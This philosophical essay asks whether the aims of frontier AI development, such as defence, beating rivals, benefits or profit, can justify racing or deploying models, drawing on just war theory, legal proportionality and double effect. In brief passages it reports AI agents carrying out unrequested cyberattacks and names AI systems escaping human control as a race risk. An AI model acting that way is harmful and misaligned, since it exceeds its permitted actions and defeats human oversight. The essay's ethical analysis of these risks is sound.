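# Can the aim of an AI race or deployment justify it?

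## What is being judged, and against which criteria

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. The companies and governments that do this work commonly defend it by its aim, meaning the outcome they want, such as cures and economic growth, defence against people who would misuse AI, or keeping a dangerous rival from building such systems first. Critics answer that the real aims are profit and prestige, or that no aim could justify the risk, which on the gravest accounts includes human extinction. Many of the criteria that writers now apply to AI come from the ethics of war and human-rights law, where philosophers and lawyers have long had to decide when a good aim justifies a harmful undertaking.

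Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic had tried to avoid both through what he calls a race to the top, in which developers compete on safety as well as sales. By September 2026 he thought this insufficient and proposed steps to slow the industry down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of agents from OpenAI, a rival developer, had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. These developments changed his judgement of the pace but not his view of what AI is for, so the decision to build AI and the speed of building it need to be judged separately.

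### Four acts

The most basic act to judge is running a development programme at all. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent people in all cognitive work. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that most writing on the ethics of AGI deals with alignment, or making AI systems pursue goals that fit human values, and so takes for granted that somebody should build it. The paper places the burden of proof on proponents, who would have to show that the risks are manageable, but it does not call for a ban. Its argument is contestable because it starts from doubts about whether general intelligence has been good for the long-term survival of species. The demand for a justification can stand without that premise, because anyone who exposes other people to grave danger owes them one.

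Speeding up a programme in order to win is a separate act from building the technology, and a reason to build is not automatically a reason to hurry. Future patients, for example, have a reason to want a cure that arrives in fifteen years, whoever finds it. Still, the benefits of a technology can give some reason to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a paper by two philosophers who oppose racing, grants that if safe AGI would bring large benefits, it is better to have them sooner, other things being equal. The wish to beat a rival is different because it concerns speed from the start.

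A developer that has built a model must still decide whether to release it, keep it in-house, or give it only to selected users for stated purposes. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), describes how this question arose at OpenAI, where he worked for three years on keeping advanced systems under control. While the company was drafting its framework for dangerous capabilities, a senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a system in the highest risk category. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such systems unless it could first lower the risk, and the company made that commitment.

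Finally, we can judge a person's decision to work on any of this. An employee may share the organisation's aim, or may have joined for an aim that has since lapsed. Saunders imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s who joins the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, to keep Hitler from having the only one. He hopes he would have resigned, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. The project continued without its original reason, but whether the United States should have continued it is a separate question from whether Rotblat should have stayed.

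### Two definitions of a race

In ordinary use, an AI race is AI development whose pace is set mainly by the wish to get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, on which an actor races to AGI when its decisions about frontier AI come primarily from the goal of speeding up its own development to reach AGI before others. Such an actor has reason to avoid any rule or self-restraint that would slow its own work, and to slow its competitors' work where it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race needs a goal state. Countries compete over economic output, but they are not in a GDP race, because no level of output counts as winning. For AGI, the goal state would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else.

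Saunders defines racing by the racer's excuse. Suppose an action would be bad, judged by its effects on everybody but Alice. She is racing if she takes it anyway because it raises her chance of beating Bob, and she thinks both that the world is better off if she wins than if he does and that this gain outweighs the harm. Bob does not have to speed up in response, and the race does not need a finishing line, since a general advantage over Bob is enough.

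The two definitions classify some cases differently. A company that hurries towards AGI purely to get rich is racing by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition but not by Saunders's, because it doesn't claim that the world gains from its victory. Another company might develop at a moderate pace but release one model with too little testing, on the ground that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the market. Saunders would call that release racing, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would do so only if the goal of reaching AGI first governed the company's decisions generally.

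They also give different answers about whether a race is under way now. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think there was a race to AGI, although much of the rhetoric assumed one. Saunders holds that anyone at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic who believes slower progress across the field would be better for the world is working for a racer. Amodei now believes something close to that about slower progress, so by Saunders's rule his own company is in a race, however careful it is. Of his two reasons for building AI, the fear of ceding it to authoritarian powers fits the rule better because it concerns who should win, while the hope of curing diseases would be a reason to build even without a rival.

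The papers also differ on whom the race is supposed to benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue mainly against the view that racing serves a nation's self-interest. They say a moral case for racing needs the extra premise that this nation's victory would be much better for the world, and they think the same objections defeat both cases. Saunders's definition already includes the moral premise. The question of justification should focus on that premise, because people in other countries could not be expected to accept national advantage alone as a reason for racing.

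### The criteria and their origins

The oldest of the three sets of criteria comes from just war theory, a tradition meant to permit some wars and forbid the rest. In *Question 40. War* (New Advent's edition) of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas required a just war to have the authority of a sovereign, a just cause and a rightful intention. Later writers added to these three criteria, and Seth Lazar lists the usual modern six in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*.

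A second set of criteria comes from human-rights law. When a government measure restricts a right, judges in much of the world apply a sequence of tests known as proportionality analysis. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, trace its spread from Germany to Canada, South Africa, Israel and the European courts, and describe four steps in its full form.

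The third set is Saunders's own. He wrote it for people inside AI companies, and he preferred principles to case-by-case estimates of consequences because a person making such estimates may be misinformed, biased or deliberately misled. The first two principles concern what he calls high-risk decisions, where reasonable arguments suggest that one option carries some risk of disaster. His example is the worry, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists' calculations resolved the worry, but Saunders would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker. The other six principles are meant to prevent unnecessary races.

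| Criterion | What it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | The war aims to prevent a wrong grave enough to fight over | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| Legitimate authority | Whoever wages the war has the standing to do so | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| Right intention | That actor really pursues the just cause and does not use it as a pretext | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
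| Prospect of success | The war is likely enough to achieve its aim | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| Proportionality | The good achieved outweighs the harm done, each given its moral weight | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| Necessity, or last resort | No less harmful course would achieve the aim | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| Legitimate aim | The constitution allows the government to pursue this purpose | Stone Sweet and Mathews |
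| Suitability | The measure bears a rational relation to the purpose | Stone Sweet and Mathews |
| Necessity | The measure curtails the right no more than the purpose requires | Stone Sweet and Mathews |
| Balancing | The benefits outweigh the cost to the right | Stone Sweet and Mathews |
| Principle 1 | Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow | Saunders |
| Principle 2 | Impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit | Saunders |
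| Principle 3 | Have a plan for leaving the race | Saunders |
| Principle 4 | Keep accurate information about how close the rival is | Saunders |
| Principle 5 | Judge how bad the rival's victory would be, and weigh that against the risks of racing | Saunders |
| Principle 6 | Make a serious attempt at alternatives | Saunders |
| Principle 7 | Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account | Saunders |
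| Principle 8 | Notice when you can no longer keep to your own principles | Saunders |

Necessity and proportionality recur in all three sets, and people often confuse them. Lazar separates them with a case of self-defence. If someone is trying to kill me, killing her is proportionate, but if I could stop her by knocking her out, killing her is unnecessary and therefore wrong. The proportionality test compares the act with doing nothing about the threat, while the necessity test compares it with every other course that might avert or reduce the threat. In an AI race, the first test compares the dangers of racing with what would happen if the rival arrived first and nobody did anything about it. The second compares racing with treaties, slower development and any other way of dealing with the rival.

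How important the aim itself must be varies between legal tests. Some courts, including the European Court of Human Rights, usually skip the legitimate-aim step and look only at how the means relate to the end. British judges require more. According to *The case for replicable structured full proportionality analysis*, they first consider whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. A government's purpose can therefore be lawful but not important enough to justify the harm. Stone Sweet and Mathews warn that the procedure does not dictate an answer, so two judges can follow every step and still disagree.

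Writers on war disagree about whether a just war must meet every criterion. Keith Tidman, in *Just War Theory* (2026), says it must, and he takes right intention to exclude the lure of material gain. Lazar thinks that only necessity and proportionality are strictly required. On his account, a war can fail the other criteria and still be permissible because every alternative is worse, and those criteria matter mostly because they affect whether the war is necessary and proportionate. This disagreement affects how to judge a firm that cites national security while it stands to earn billions. Proof that profit was the real aim would be enough to decide against the firm on Tidman's view, but would be only one consideration on Lazar's.

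### Preparing for war

Building frontier AI is more like building an arsenal than fighting a war, and just war theory had little to say about arsenals for most of its history. The philosopher Ned Dobos addresses the justice of preparing for war, or *jus ante bellum*, in his book *Ethics, Security, and The War Machine*. In *The Morality of Militarization*, a review of the book, Nicholas Parkin (2020) sorts the harms that Dobos attributes to standing armies into those to soldiers, those to society (including coups), and a greater likelihood of war, because neighbours who feel threatened may strike first. Dobos does not conclude that armies should not exist, but he puts the burden of argument on their defenders. *Justice between Wars* (2021) extends the inquiry to procurement, training and the posture of forces, which states decide years before any fighting.

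Parkin concludes that leaders cannot truthfully call war a last resort if they lack alternatives because they never prepared any. The same reasoning would apply to a government that calls an AI race unavoidable without having tried to reach an agreement.

In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, Cécile Fabre argues that failing to prepare for a danger can itself be wrong. In her example, someone watches a child drown and pleads that he cannot swim. If he could have foreseen the danger and easily learnt to swim, he was wrong not to learn. States likewise have what she calls a prospective duty to build the capacity to protect people from attacks they can foresee. This is close to the best version of the defensive case for frontier AI. But Fabre holds that preparation is impermissible if it imposes burdens on third parties that they could not reasonably be expected to bear. She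 also holds that people who wrongfully create a future danger must accept heavier burdens in preparing to meet it. A developer whose own models add to the threat of misuse could therefore owe more towards defence than a bystander does, but owing more would not in itself permit the developer to build more models.

Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, apply just preparation to weapons that use machine learning to find and select targets, a narrower subject than frontier AI. They accept that a state may invest in such weapons to protect its population, but give it two duties. It must test a weapon rigorously for safety and compliance with the law before deploying it. It must also develop the weapon in ways that limit the chance of a security dilemma, in which other states feel threatened and rush out their own weapons without adequate testing.

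Several features of AI make that dilemma more likely. Inspectors cannot see software from outside as they can see a missile, assessments of a rival's capability go out of date quickly, and the same technology has many uses. States also have little shared experience to draw on when negotiating limits. Regan and Davidovic therefore say states should avoid public talk of an "AI arms race", since it leads other states to think they must hurry to be safe. On their view, a government is responsible for how its programme looks from abroad as well as for what the programme contains.

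### Where the comparison with war strains

A state that goes to war knows that it will kill people, whereas a developer that trains a more capable model may harm nobody or may contribute to a catastrophe, and cannot say with confidence how likely either is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the human-rights test to AI, concludes that aims such as medical research or national defence could never justify development if the result were human extinction. That is hard to dispute, but it takes the disaster as given, while the people deciding whether to build face only a chance of it. For war, Lazar proposes comparing expected harms, weighting each possible harm by its probability, though he adds that this simple move hides unsolved problems. Those problems are worse with AI because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the odds.

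The harm would also fall on different people. Aquinas held that the people attacked in a just war must deserve it because of some fault. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt has done nothing to cause it, so they are more like bystanders in a war than like the enemy. The builders are at risk too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list AI systems escaping human control and preventive war by a frightened rival among the risks of a race, and either could harm the winner. Many theorists allow a state at war to give extra weight to its own citizens, but this does less to excuse the risk in an AI race, because those same citizens could die if the programme goes wrong. Sharing the danger may be evidence of a developer's sincerity, but it doesn't give the other people at risk a say in the decision.

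War ethics addresses states, and courts apply the proportionality test mainly to the acts of governments, but companies do much of the work on frontier AI. Aquinas held that private individuals may not declare war because they can take their grievance to a superior. A company worried about a reckless competitor in its own country also has a superior, since it can ask the government to restrain both of them. It has no such recourse against a competitor backed by a foreign state, so its position begins to resemble a sovereign's, though it lacks a sovereign's authority.

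## Whether an aim can make an act right or wrong

Tidman and Lazar disagree about whether a war fought for the wrong reason can still be just, and philosophers have a similar disagreement about acts in general. Suppose two companies train identical models with identical safeguards and release them on the same day to the same kinds of customers. The models are good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both the people who protect hospitals and power grids and the people who attack them. One company, the profit firm, releases its model to make money, while the other, the defence firm, wants to equip the defenders. The managers of both foresee that some customers will misuse the model, and know there is a small chance of a catastrophe. If aims affect what people may do, one release could be permissible and the other wrong, even though their effects are the same.

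### The case that aims matter

Aquinas held that aims affect what people may do. He thought that war requires a rightful intention, meaning the intention to promote good and avoid evil, and that a depraved intention makes a war impermissible even if it meets his other two criteria. He illustrated depraved intentions by quoting Augustine, a theologian of late antiquity, who condemned the desire to do harm, the thirst for vengeance and "a lust for domination".

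The defence firm passes this test easily. The profit firm is harder to judge, because Augustine's list does not mention greed but ends with "other such things". Aquinas also quotes Augustine's remark that the Gospel tells soldiers to be satisfied with their pay, which implies that taking pay does not make a soldier's service wrong. By the same reasoning, earning money from a release would not be wrong in itself, but it would become wrong if the managers wanted the money so badly that they stopped caring whom the model hurt.

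The doctrine of double effect grew out of a different passage in Aquinas, on self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Augustine had thought it wrong for a private person to kill even in self-defence. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, saving the defender's life and killing the attacker. The defender may act if he intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes the premise behind this argument, that moral acts "take their species according to what is intended". On this view, the intention settles what kind of act somebody performs, so a surgeon and a torturer who make the same cut are doing different things.

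Later Catholic writers turned the argument into a general rule. In Joseph Mangan's version from 1949, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

- The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The reason for allowing the bad effect is grave enough in proportion to it.

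The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a further condition, that people consider less harmful alternatives and try to minimise the harm they foresee. It credits Michael Walzer, a just war theorist, with showing that they must also accept some extra risk themselves, or give up part of the benefit, to keep the harm small.

Philosophers usually test the doctrine of double effect on a pair of bombers. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) describes two pilots on the just side of a war who each bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital, killing the same children. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber targets the facility only because hitting it is the best way to demolish the hospital, and he wants the deaths to frighten the enemy government into surrender. The doctrine permits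 the tactical raid if the military gain is large enough, and forbids the terror raid. McMahan thinks this difference explains why most people condemn terrorism but accept that some wars are just even though they also kill innocent people.

It is less obvious why the pilot's intention should matter to anyone else. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose view McMahan reports with sympathy, held that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm. He thought using people in this way could still be justified, but only by a larger benefit than the same harm would need as a side effect. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* gives another answer, that intending a death shapes a person's character differently from knowingly causing one. That may well be true, but it doesn't give the victims their own grounds for complaint.

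Double effect puts both companies on the side of the tactical bomber, because neither wants anybody to be hurt or needs it to happen. One earns its money from subscriptions, and the other succeeds when defenders repair their software. Mangan's second condition could still be a problem for the profit firm, because its managers want income, while the good effect that might outweigh the harm is protection. They could reply that they do intend to protect customers, as their way of earning the income, but this reply would be weaker if they were equally happy to earn it from attackers.

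McMahan defends the view that intentions affect permissibility, but he sets a lower standard for motives than Tidman does. He holds that people need not act for the best reason, as long as they don't act for a wrongful one. A person who refrains from stealing only because he fears prison acts permissibly. Ordinary profit-seeking would presumably be an acceptable motive too, so McMahan's view gives no reason to condemn only the profit firm. He also observes that few people have ever thought a good intention could make an otherwise impermissible act permissible. If the release would be wrong for a firm with neutral motives, it is wrong for the defence firm too.

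### Thomson's pilot and Scanlon's two questions

In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson rejects even the idea that a bad intention can make a permissible act wrong. She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Defenders of double effect would have to tell him that it depends on what he would intend. Thomson finds this absurd, because the pilot needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and should not have to decide by "looking inward".

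Her other example is Alfred, who wants his wife to die and buys what he thinks is poison, though it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obvious that he may give it to her. He would be gravely at fault for doing so with murder in mind, but a person can be at fault for doing something permissible. She concludes that an agent's intention is irrelevant to whether the act is permissible. On her view, the two companies' releases are either both permissible or both wrong. The profit firm's managers may be worse people than the defence firm's, but before deciding, both boards should study attackers, defenders and safeguards rather than their own motives.

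McMahan replies that nobody proposed introspection as a method for deciding what one may do. People who want to act rightly usually judge what they may do before they form an intention, so they have no intention to examine yet. The terror bomber, however, already has a plan, and he can sensibly ask whether he may carry it out for the reason he has. As for Alfred, McMahan says that "permissible" has several senses, depending on whether an act is judged by the facts, the available evidence or the agent's beliefs. Alfred may give his wife the medicine judging by the facts, but not judging by his own beliefs.

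That distinction matters for AI because no developer knows in advance how a release will turn out. A reckless release that happens to do no damage may be permissible relative to the facts, but a board deciding beforehand has to go by the evidence. If both firms have the same evidence, permissibility relative to the evidence does not distinguish between them either.

If intention is irrelevant, as Thomson holds, she needs another explanation of why terror bombing is wrong. She suggests that it is mostly, or even always, unnecessary for any acceptable purpose in war. McMahan objects that terror bombing would then become permissible whenever it worked slightly better than bombing factories, as many generals and politicians have believed it does. Thomson's argument is therefore more convincing for the two companies, where neither plan depends on harming anyone, than for the bombers.

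In *Moral Dimensions*, T. M. Scanlon (2008) explains why double effect, which he thinks is mistaken, seems right to so many people. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010), a critical review of the book, describes two questions that Scanlon thinks people confuse. Someone deciding what to do asks whether an act is permissible, which depends on whether there is a principle permitting it that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone judging the decision asks whether the agent gave the right weight to the right considerations. If I break a promise for selfish reasons, my selfishness shows that I decided badly, but the act is wrong because I promised. Similarly, if the profit firm's managers treated revenue as reason enough to endanger the public, they would deserve criticism even if the release were permissible on other grounds.

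Scanlon accepts that intention can affect whether an act is permissible, because it helps predict what the agent will do next and can make an act wrong when the agent misleads others about it. But he denies that intention is a basic reason why an act is wrong, partly because he thinks permissibility concerns only what people can choose, and they can't choose what to see as a reason. McMahan considers a person who could easily save a stranger's life but doesn't see her need as a reason to do so. McMahan argues that if her need were his only reason to save her, he couldn't choose to act on it, and it would follow from Scanlon's view that he may let her die, which is hard to accept.

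Lillehammer objects with cases in which a person's only aim is to harm. In one, someone tells your friends a true but embarrassing story in your presence, purely to humiliate you. In another, a bomber kills civilians simply to exterminate them, with no thought of winning the war. It is difficult to say what is wrong with these acts without mentioning why the person did them. The objection seems sound, but it does not apply to either company, because neither wants harm for its own sake.

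### Whether a sufficient justification exists

A position between double effect and the claim that only results matter holds that an act is permissible if a sufficient justification for it exists, even if the person who does it acts for some other reason. Scanlon sets out this view in his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, an exchange with Dancy. Suppose a raid would hit a munitions plant and also kill enough civilians to undermine public support for the war. According to Scanlon, the raid is permissible exactly when destroying the plant is enough to justify it. The loss of public support does not help justify the raid, and a justified raid does not become wrong because the commander is counting on that loss.

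The same method applies to the companies. Each release is permissible if it would be permissible as an effort to equip defenders, given its actual dangers and prospects. The profit firm may therefore release its model if the protection is worth the danger, even though its managers care about something else, and the defence firm must hold back if the protection is not worth the danger, however sincere its managers are.

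Scanlon is stricter than Thomson about which results can justify harm. He suggests that, apart from cases such as self-defence, what others gain from a person's being killed or injured cannot justify an exception to the rule against harming people. He admits he has not worked out exactly how to state this limit. Suppose criminals used one of the models to shut down a hospital, and the shock led governments to regulate AI properly. Someone who looked only at results might count the new laws among the benefits of the release, but on Scanlon's view they could not help justify it.

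McMahan objects that a military advantage matters only because it helps a just cause, which a terror raid might help just as much. Scanlon therefore needs to explain why destroying a factory may justify civilian deaths and frightening a population may not. This criticism applies less to the defence firm's case, because keeping a hospital's computers running is good in itself.

### A catastrophe as a side effect

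The four conditions of double effect can be applied in turn to the risk of a catastrophe, such as a devastating attack by a customer or an AI system that escapes human control. Training and releasing software is not wrong in itself, so the first condition is met unless one thinks that nobody should build such systems. Neither firm intends a catastrophe, which would ruin the profit firm and defeat the purpose of the defence firm. Thomson tests whether a plan uses a person by asking whether it would still work if that person vanished. By the same test, a catastrophe is not a means to anything either firm wants, because both plans would work better without it.

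That leaves proportionality to do nearly all the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating a lack of intention as a sufficient excuse, with the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may intend only to relieve the pain, but no one would accept the defence. The entry also reports five things that Catholic writers consider under proportionality:

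- how bad the effect is
- how far it depends on the act
- how close it is to the act
- how certain it is
- how strong the duty to prevent it is

The firms' different aims don't change how bad the possible effects are, how likely they are, or how far they depend on someone else's choice. Human extinction is about as bad as an effect can be. An attack by a customer depends partly on the customer's choice, whereas an AI system might escape control without anyone else doing wrong. The odds of either are unknown.

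The people at risk are also bystanders, and Thomson doubts that a lack of bad intent does much to justify killing bystanders. In one of her cases, a runaway trolley is heading towards you and you can save yourself only by blowing it up, which would also kill someone standing next to the track. She thinks you may not do it, even though you would not intend the death. The tactical bomber does much the same thing, so if his raid is permissible, it must be because there is a war on and the stakes are higher. McMahan agrees about the stakes and adds that most people would allow the explosion if it saved five lives. The firms impose only a risk of death, rather than the certain death in Thomson's cases, but her reasoning still implies that they need to show how much is at stake and cannot rely on not having intended harm.

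Aquinas himself may have been stricter still. Weiss (2017) argues that he ruled out causing any foreseeable death of an innocent person, even an unintended one. If so, his view does not support people who cite him to defend a dangerous project.

Some risks are harder to describe as side effects because they are chosen as a means. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient imposes a smaller risk of death to remove a larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the surgeon does intend to impose a risk, so double effect cannot explain why the operation is permissible. A developer who claims to replace a careless rival's model with a safer one makes a similar argument, but the public has not consented to the risk in the way a patient normally consents to surgery.

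### A plan to dominate

Suppose a third developer trains the same model to gain a decisive strategic advantage and force its rivals to accept its terms. This plan uses harm as a means, because it works only if people in other countries lose the power to refuse, much as the terror bomber's plan works only if his victims die. The strict Catholic version of double effect rules the plan out before proportionality is considered, so the promise of later peace or prosperity cannot justify it. Under Quinn's version, the plan could still be justified, but only by a larger benefit than would be needed if the same harm were a side effect. Aquinas, who took the phrase "lust for domination" from Augustine, would also condemn a developer who wanted power over others for its own sake.

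The planners might reply that they want only security, and that their rivals' loss of independence is a side effect. A harm can be so close to the chosen means that it is hard to say whether somebody intends it, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution. Quinn avoided part of the difficulty by asking whether someone harms people by deliberately involving them in something in order to gain from their involvement. Forcing a population to submit would count as this kind of harm, even if the planners took no pleasure in its submission.

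Some aims that set a rival back are permissible. A company that wins customers with a better product takes nothing that its competitor had a right to keep, and a state may aim to disable an aggressor's weapons. A government might seek the best medical AI while foreseeing that other countries will depend on it. That dependence would be a side effect, and the government would have to justify it as proportionate.

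Observers should choose their description carefully. Joshua Knobe's research, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who already dislikes a leading AI company may therefore be too quick to call dominance its aim.

Thomson could agree that subjugating other countries would be wrong, but she would say it is wrong because of what happens to the people in them. The desire to dominate would not by itself make the training run impermissible. In practice this makes little difference, because a developer that plans to dominate others is likely to use its model differently from the two firms, and its programme will then have different effects.

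### Whose aim counts

Unlike a single pilot, a company has founders, investors and staff who may want different things. Aquinas asks for an upright intention in "those who engage in the war", which seems to include more people than the ruler. If that standard applied literally to companies, one engineer's greed could make an otherwise worthwhile project wrong.

McMahan describes a commander who must choose between an incompetent pilot who would bomb a military facility for the right reason and a skilled pilot who would bomb it to kill the children next door. The raid is justified as an attack on the facility. McMahan thinks that the skilled pilot would act impermissibly but that the commander may send him anyway, because people in authority are responsible for what their subordinates do, not for their subordinates' motives. Likewise, a founder could hire engineers who care only about money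 or prestige, as long as they do the same work as engineers with better motives. But an engineer with good motives may still act wrongly by working for leaders with a wrongful plan, because her work helps them carry it out.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can have its own aims and beliefs, which its procedures form from its members' views. Part of their case is a problem with majority voting that could easily arise on a company's board. Suppose three directors will each accept a defensive reason for releasing a model only if they think the threat is serious and the model would help.

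| Director | Is the threat serious? | Would the model help defenders? | Is there a defensive reason to release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investor | Yes | No | No |
| Staff representative | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two factual questions and draws the conclusion from the results, the company has a defensive reason that only the founder accepts. The company has no defensive reason if the board votes directly on the conclusion. All three members might still agree to release the model, the investor for the revenue and the staff representative for the research. Outsiders could then learn very little about the company's aim from a unanimous vote.

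Whose aim matters therefore depends on the question. We need to know what the founder wants to judge the founder's character, but we can better predict what the company will do in two years by knowing who can replace the chief executive, set the budget or rewrite the company's purpose. If investors hold those powers, a founder's sincere wish to protect hospitals is weak evidence that the company will protect them when doing so becomes expensive.

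Disagreement inside a company can also lead to deception. Scanlon describes a person who explains her election strategy to a friend without knowing that he plans to run for the same office. The friend wrongs her by letting her continue, since she wouldn't confide in him if she knew. An AI company similarly wrongs its engineers if it recruits them with talk of defence when its controlling owners care only about revenue. It may also wrong a government whose officials share information about their weaknesses on the understanding that defence comes first. Deceiving these people is wrong even if the release itself is permissible.

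### How an aim matters if Thomson is right

Even if Thomson is right that intentions do not decide what is permissible, the aim used to justify an act limits which benefits count towards justifying it. If protecting hospitals is what justifies the danger, the profit-seeking firm cannot also count its shareholders' gains.

An agent's aims are also evidence of what it will do later, as Scanlon accepts. The two companies act identically on the day of release, but they may act differently later. Suppose defenders finish repairing the flaws the model can find, and most of the remaining buyers look like attackers. The defence firm then has a reason to stop selling, while the profit firm has a reason to continue unless the law or its reputation prevents it. A regulator could therefore reasonably treat the firms differently from the start, by requiring the profit firm to accept binding limits on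 future sales. But firms can easily misstate their aims, so the regulator would need to compare those statements with the firms' conduct.

Finally, an aim helps determine when an effort should stop. Aquinas says people wage a just war to gain peace, which gives the war an end point. He also allows fighting on holy days when the safety of the community requires it, but only until the necessity has passed. Rotblat applied similar reasoning when he left the Manhattan Project. If the only justification for releasing a dangerous model is that defenders need it, that justification lapses once they have a safer tool that works as well. The profit firm then has the same duty to withdraw its model as the defence firm, but its managers would have no reason of their own to check whether defenders had such a tool.

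## Which aims could justify building frontier AI

People who build frontier AI, or want their country to build it, mostly cite five aims: defending the public against misuse, keeping an authoritarian rival from dominance, bringing cures, growth and knowledge, making money, and being first. An aim can help justify endangering other people only if those people have their own reason to want it achieved. How much reason they have varies a good deal among the five aims, and the same programme often serves several of them.

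### Arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons

Governments have had to defend dangerous technology before. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass (2020) examines six reasons states have given since 1945 for acquiring nuclear weapons. He takes them seriously as moral arguments, partly because citizens of nuclear powers who ignore them seem to confirm the complaint that rich countries are arrogant. He finds that most are badly flawed and that the two best, self-defence and supreme emergency, apply to far fewer states than claim them.

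| Rationale | Claim about nuclear weapons | Bass's main objection | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | If some states may have them, others may too | One state's wrong does not license another's | Other countries may build whatever America builds |
| Nationalism | They prove a nation's greatness | Humanity should not bear risks for one nation's glory | Being first proves national strength |
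| Democratic legitimacy | Democracies are trustworthy owners | In a crisis one leader decides alone | Democracies should lead because they answer to voters |
| Self-defence | Weaker states cannot otherwise deter attack | Defence must respect the claims of other countries | Defenders need AI against attackers who have it |
| Peaceful effects | Deterrence prevents wars | The evidence is uncertain and failure would be catastrophic | Growth and better information would reduce conflict |
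| Supreme emergency | An extreme threat suspends ordinary rules for a time | Such threats are very rare, and the weapons outlast them | Losing to a rival would mean totalitarian rule |

Consistency is a weak argument for letting more countries have the bomb. Bass observes that if one neighbour buys a flamethrower, you might not urge everybody else on the street to get one. He also points out that nuclear weapons lift nobody out of poverty. AI might cure diseases, so the argument is stronger for AI. A country without frontier AI could lack something its people need, which would give it a claim to the benefits but not necessarily to its own programme. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 made a similar distinction. States that gave up the bomb kept access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate disarmament. Bass says the nuclear powers have not kept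 their side of the agreement, so other countries might distrust a similar offer about AI.

The argument from peaceful effects can also be made for AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that AGI might ease tensions through economic growth, help to monitor arms-control agreements, and make leaders less likely to misjudge each other. They also warn that it could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and make states fear that the balance of power is shifting against them. The argument depends on odds that nobody can estimate with confidence. Bass's objection to nuclear optimists applies here too. He writes that some people might accept a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war to avoid a 99 per cent chance of a conventional attack, but no sensible person would accept the trade at 50 per cent each.

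### Defence against misuse

The defensive case is clearest in software. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), the web browser Firefox received more security fixes in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Its developers had access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Preventing attacks on banks or hospitals resembles a just cause in war, because the attackers would be doing wrong and the victims have a right to protection.

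The ability to repair software also helps people break into it. Repairers and intruders both need a model to read a program, find an error that would let an outsider do something the programmers did not intend, and check that the error is real. The repairer must then write a correction and get it onto every computer that runs the program, while the intruder needs only one computer that nobody has updated. Mythos Preview can also combine several flaws, which may give an intruder access that no single flaw would. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. It also quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the model, which Anthropic presents as a tool for repairs, to a "fully automatic Gatling gun".

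This aim counts in favour of building a model only if the threat would exist whether or not the developer went ahead, and if the model would help defenders more than attackers. The second condition may hold in some fields and not in others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei sees some hope that defence can keep up with attack in computing if people invest in it. He is more worried about biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself but detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly. A developer therefore cannot use a model's success at repairing browsers to justify building it if it is equally good at designing biological viruses.

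The obvious objection is that the developer offers protection from a danger it is helping to create. The developer's best reply is that the flaws were in the software before the model existed, so each repair removes an opening that an attacker might have found anyway. This is a good reply for old software that people can update. But it justifies only as much capability as the repairs require, and it would not justify a successor model that found flaws faster than programmers could fix them.

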